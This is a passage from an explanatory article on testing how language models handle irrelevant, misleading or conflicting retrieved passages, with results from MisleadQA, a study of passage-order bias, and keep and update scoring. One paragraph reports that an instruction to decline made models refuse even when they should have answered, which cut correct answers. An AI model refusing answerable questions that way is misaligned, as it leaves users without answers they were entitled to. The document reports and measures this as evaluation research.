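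They tested the model on all three kinds of passage. With unrelated passages, it did about as well as a model trained and tested without retrieval, whereas random passages lowered an untrained model's accuracy by more than 10 points on average. With the top result, it scored 45.7% on the simple questions, compared with 42.4% for the best untrained version of the much larger Llama 2 70B. A third model, trained only on top results, was just 0.2 points less accurate on average when the search succeeded, but 3.2 points less accurate with random passages. Training on the mixture therefore made the model rely less on bad passages without reducing the benefit of good ones.

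These are still averages, and Zhang and colleagues found with pseudo-words that individual answers can change even when accuracy stays the same. The tests show that the trained model benefits from passages that lead to the correct answer, but because they contain no deliberate knowledge conflicts, they don't show whether it would follow a relevant passage that contradicts its training.

### True statements about the wrong year

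Many misleading search results are neither false nor off-topic. California's minimum wage was $9 on 1 January 2015 and $10 a year later, so a passage about 2016 could mislead a model that has to answer for 2015. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MisleadQA*, built 959 multiple-choice questions around such cases. Each question comes with three statements:

- a correct one, such as the 2015 wage
- a true one about another time, place or person, such as the 2016 wage
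- a false one that attaches the second statement's value to the original question, such as "$10 in 2015"

The last two support the same wrong option. The tests covered six open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Each was scored only on questions it answered correctly without context, and the table shows how often the models switched to the wrong option once context was added.

| Misleading statement | Supplied alone | After the correct statement | Before the correct statement |
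|---|---|---|---|
| True, but about something else | 29.3% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| False | 75.4% | 3.9% | 38.1% |

The 29.3% partly reflects one model, OLMo 2 13B, which switched answers on 72.8% of questions. The other five averaged 20.6%. Some of the original answers were also lucky guesses. On a subset of 200 questions, the rate for true statements fell from 27.7% to 18.4% when a model had to be right under three different orders of the options. The effect is smaller, but still present, on questions the models answer reliably.

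When the researchers asked separately whether each true but inapplicable statement applied to the question, the models correctly said no 62.4% of the time. In those cases, they still chose the wrong option on 20.3% of the questions when given that statement alone. As in the experiment with Shakespeare extracts, a model can label a passage irrelevant and still change its answer because of it.

The high rate for false statements is harder to interpret. A model that answers "$10" after reading that the 2015 wage was $10 has used the text faithfully. Zhou and colleagues would count the answer as a success, but MisleadQA counts it as an error because it scores answers against the facts. The prompt did not specify whether the models should follow the text or the facts.

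The researchers then told the models to answer only from applicable context and to decline if there was none. When the context contained only the true but inapplicable statement, wrong choices fell from 29.3% to 15.1%, but correct answers also fell, from 56.8% to 7.0%, because the models declined 77.9% of the time, as the instruction required. The instruction also lowered accuracy from 98.7% to 91.3% when only the correct statement was present and the models should have answered. The rate of wrong choices alone would not have shown either drop in correct answers, so Wang and colleagues recommend reporting correct answers, wrong choices and refusals together.

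### Conflicts within the context

The effect of order in MisleadQA suggests that models favor whichever statement comes first. However, the statements followed the question, so the earlier one was also closer to the question, and the design cannot show whether order or closeness caused the effect. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of conflicting evidence, also found a preference for early text. It compiled 5,781 examples in which the supplied passages disagree. In about half, one answer is correct. In the others, such as articles with different political views, the model should write a summary that draws on all the passages.

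They estimated how much each passage contributed to a summary by having a small language model compute the summary's probability given every possible subset of the passages. A passage's contribution, called its Shapley value, is the average increase in the summary's log-probability from adding that passage to subsets of the others. The table gives the first passage's share for Llama 3.1 8B, with the approximate share it would have if all passages contributed equally.

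| Kind of disagreement | First passage's share | Equal share |
|---|---|---|
| Different people or things with the same name | 69.0% | 34% |
| Different levels of detail | 38.4% | 19% |
| Different points of view | 35.0% | 22% |

The first passage still dominated after the researchers randomly reordered the passages, which suggests that position mattered more than content. They reduced the bias by shifting the model's internal state after reading all the passages towards the average of its states after reading each one alone. On questions about conflicting dates, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 19.5% to 38.7%.

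Passage order is simpler to test than passage relevance. Reordering independent passages usually leaves the correct answer to every question unchanged, and an evaluator can produce the reordered version exactly, so a single test can cover all questions. One exception is passages from a search engine that lists its best results first. A model that trusts the first result more may be using real information, unless the developer has told it the order is arbitrary.

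### Scoring both sides

A model can score well on a test that uses only irrelevant context by ignoring all context, and on a test that measures only faithfulness by always following the context. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) includes correct context for the same item, so a model that ignores all context loses points.

The pears can supply both sides with one sentence. Start with "Ana buys 12 pears; 2 are bruised" and insert "Another 3 are mouldy." The number she bought should stay at 12, and the number of sound pears should fall from 10 to 7. An evaluator can write many such pairs and record two rates:

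- Keep rate: the share of irrelevant insertions after which the model still gives the correct answer.
- Update rate: the share of relevant insertions after which it gives the new correct answer.

A changed answer alone doesn't count toward the update rate, since a model that wrongly goes from 10 to 13 has also reacted to the insertion. The table shows five invented models that all answer correctly before the insertion.

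| Behaviour after an insertion | Keep rate | Update rate | Average | Pairs with both answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Subtracts every inserted number | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Declines to answer | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Answers each question correctly half the time, at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Uses it only when relevant | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

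A model that ignores all inserted context gets the same average score as a model that uses all of it, since each passes half of the test. An evaluator should therefore report separately how often a model ignores irrelevant context and how often it uses relevant context. Scoring pairs is stricter, because a model that always ignores or always uses the insertions then scores zero. The average also depends on how many questions of each type the test includes. Tao and Agrawal used 300 questions with passages that restated the correct answer, 300 with distracting passages and 300 with helpful ones. A model that ignored every passage would score 100% on the first two types and 0% on the third, for an average of 67%.

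The choice of questions also affected the results. The helpful set contained only questions that the model got wrong without the passage and right with it, so ordinary decoding scored 100% on it by construction. A fairer set would include every question with a relevant passage, including those where the model failed to use the passage.

Like GSM-IC, the keep rate starts from questions the model gets right, so it misses irrelevant insertions that turn wrong answers into right ones.

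### Who decides what is relevant

Whoever writes an arithmetic problem can calculate which context is relevant, as with the pears. For other questions, a program, another model or a person has to judge relevance, and their mistakes affect the score.

Tao and Agrawal checked automatically whether each passage contained the correct answer, which is a weak test of relevance. One question asks who voiced the T. rex in *The Good Dinosaur*. The "helpful" passage names Sam Elliott, the correct answer, but says only that he is an actor whose deep voice would suit such a film.

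Some of their distracting passages have the opposite problem. One question asks when the Articles of Confederation took effect, which was in March 1781. The passage says the states took until 1780 to ratify them and put the new government into operation, which is a relevant but false answer. The researchers' prompt also told models to use only the references provided, so a model that answered "1780" was marked wrong even though it had followed its instructions and the text.

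Yoran and colleagues used a natural language inference model to filter retrieved passages, discarding any that did not entail the question and answer together. This protected the language model from bad passages but also removed good ones. They examined cases where the inference model gave a low entailment score even though retrieval had led to the correct answer. In about half of these cases, the passage did entail the generated text and the inference model was wrong. In at least a third of the rest, the generated text was correct but the passage did not entail it directly, probably because the language model had combined the passage with its own knowledge. Whether a passage is useful can therefore depend on what the language model already knows.

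People agree most when the criterion is explicit. Each statement in MisleadQA names its year, place or subject, and two annotators both approved 149 of 150 sampled items. Before this check, two language models had flagged 266 candidate items and a human reviewer had removed 64 of them. Agreement was much lower when Yang and colleagues asked two annotators to judge how evenly a summary used conflicting passages. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

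Such disagreement makes scores harder to interpret. If a tenth of the insertions labelled irrelevant are actually relevant, a model that handles every insertion correctly gets a keep rate of about 90%, while one that ignores them all gets 100%. Training on those labels would push a model towards ignoring every insertion. An evaluator can drop the insertions that annotators dispute, but the remaining cases will be easier than those in real use. Demir and colleagues' labels for demographic pairs suggest a better option, a third category for cases where either answer is acceptable. Reporting the size of that category would show how much of the test depends on contested judgements.
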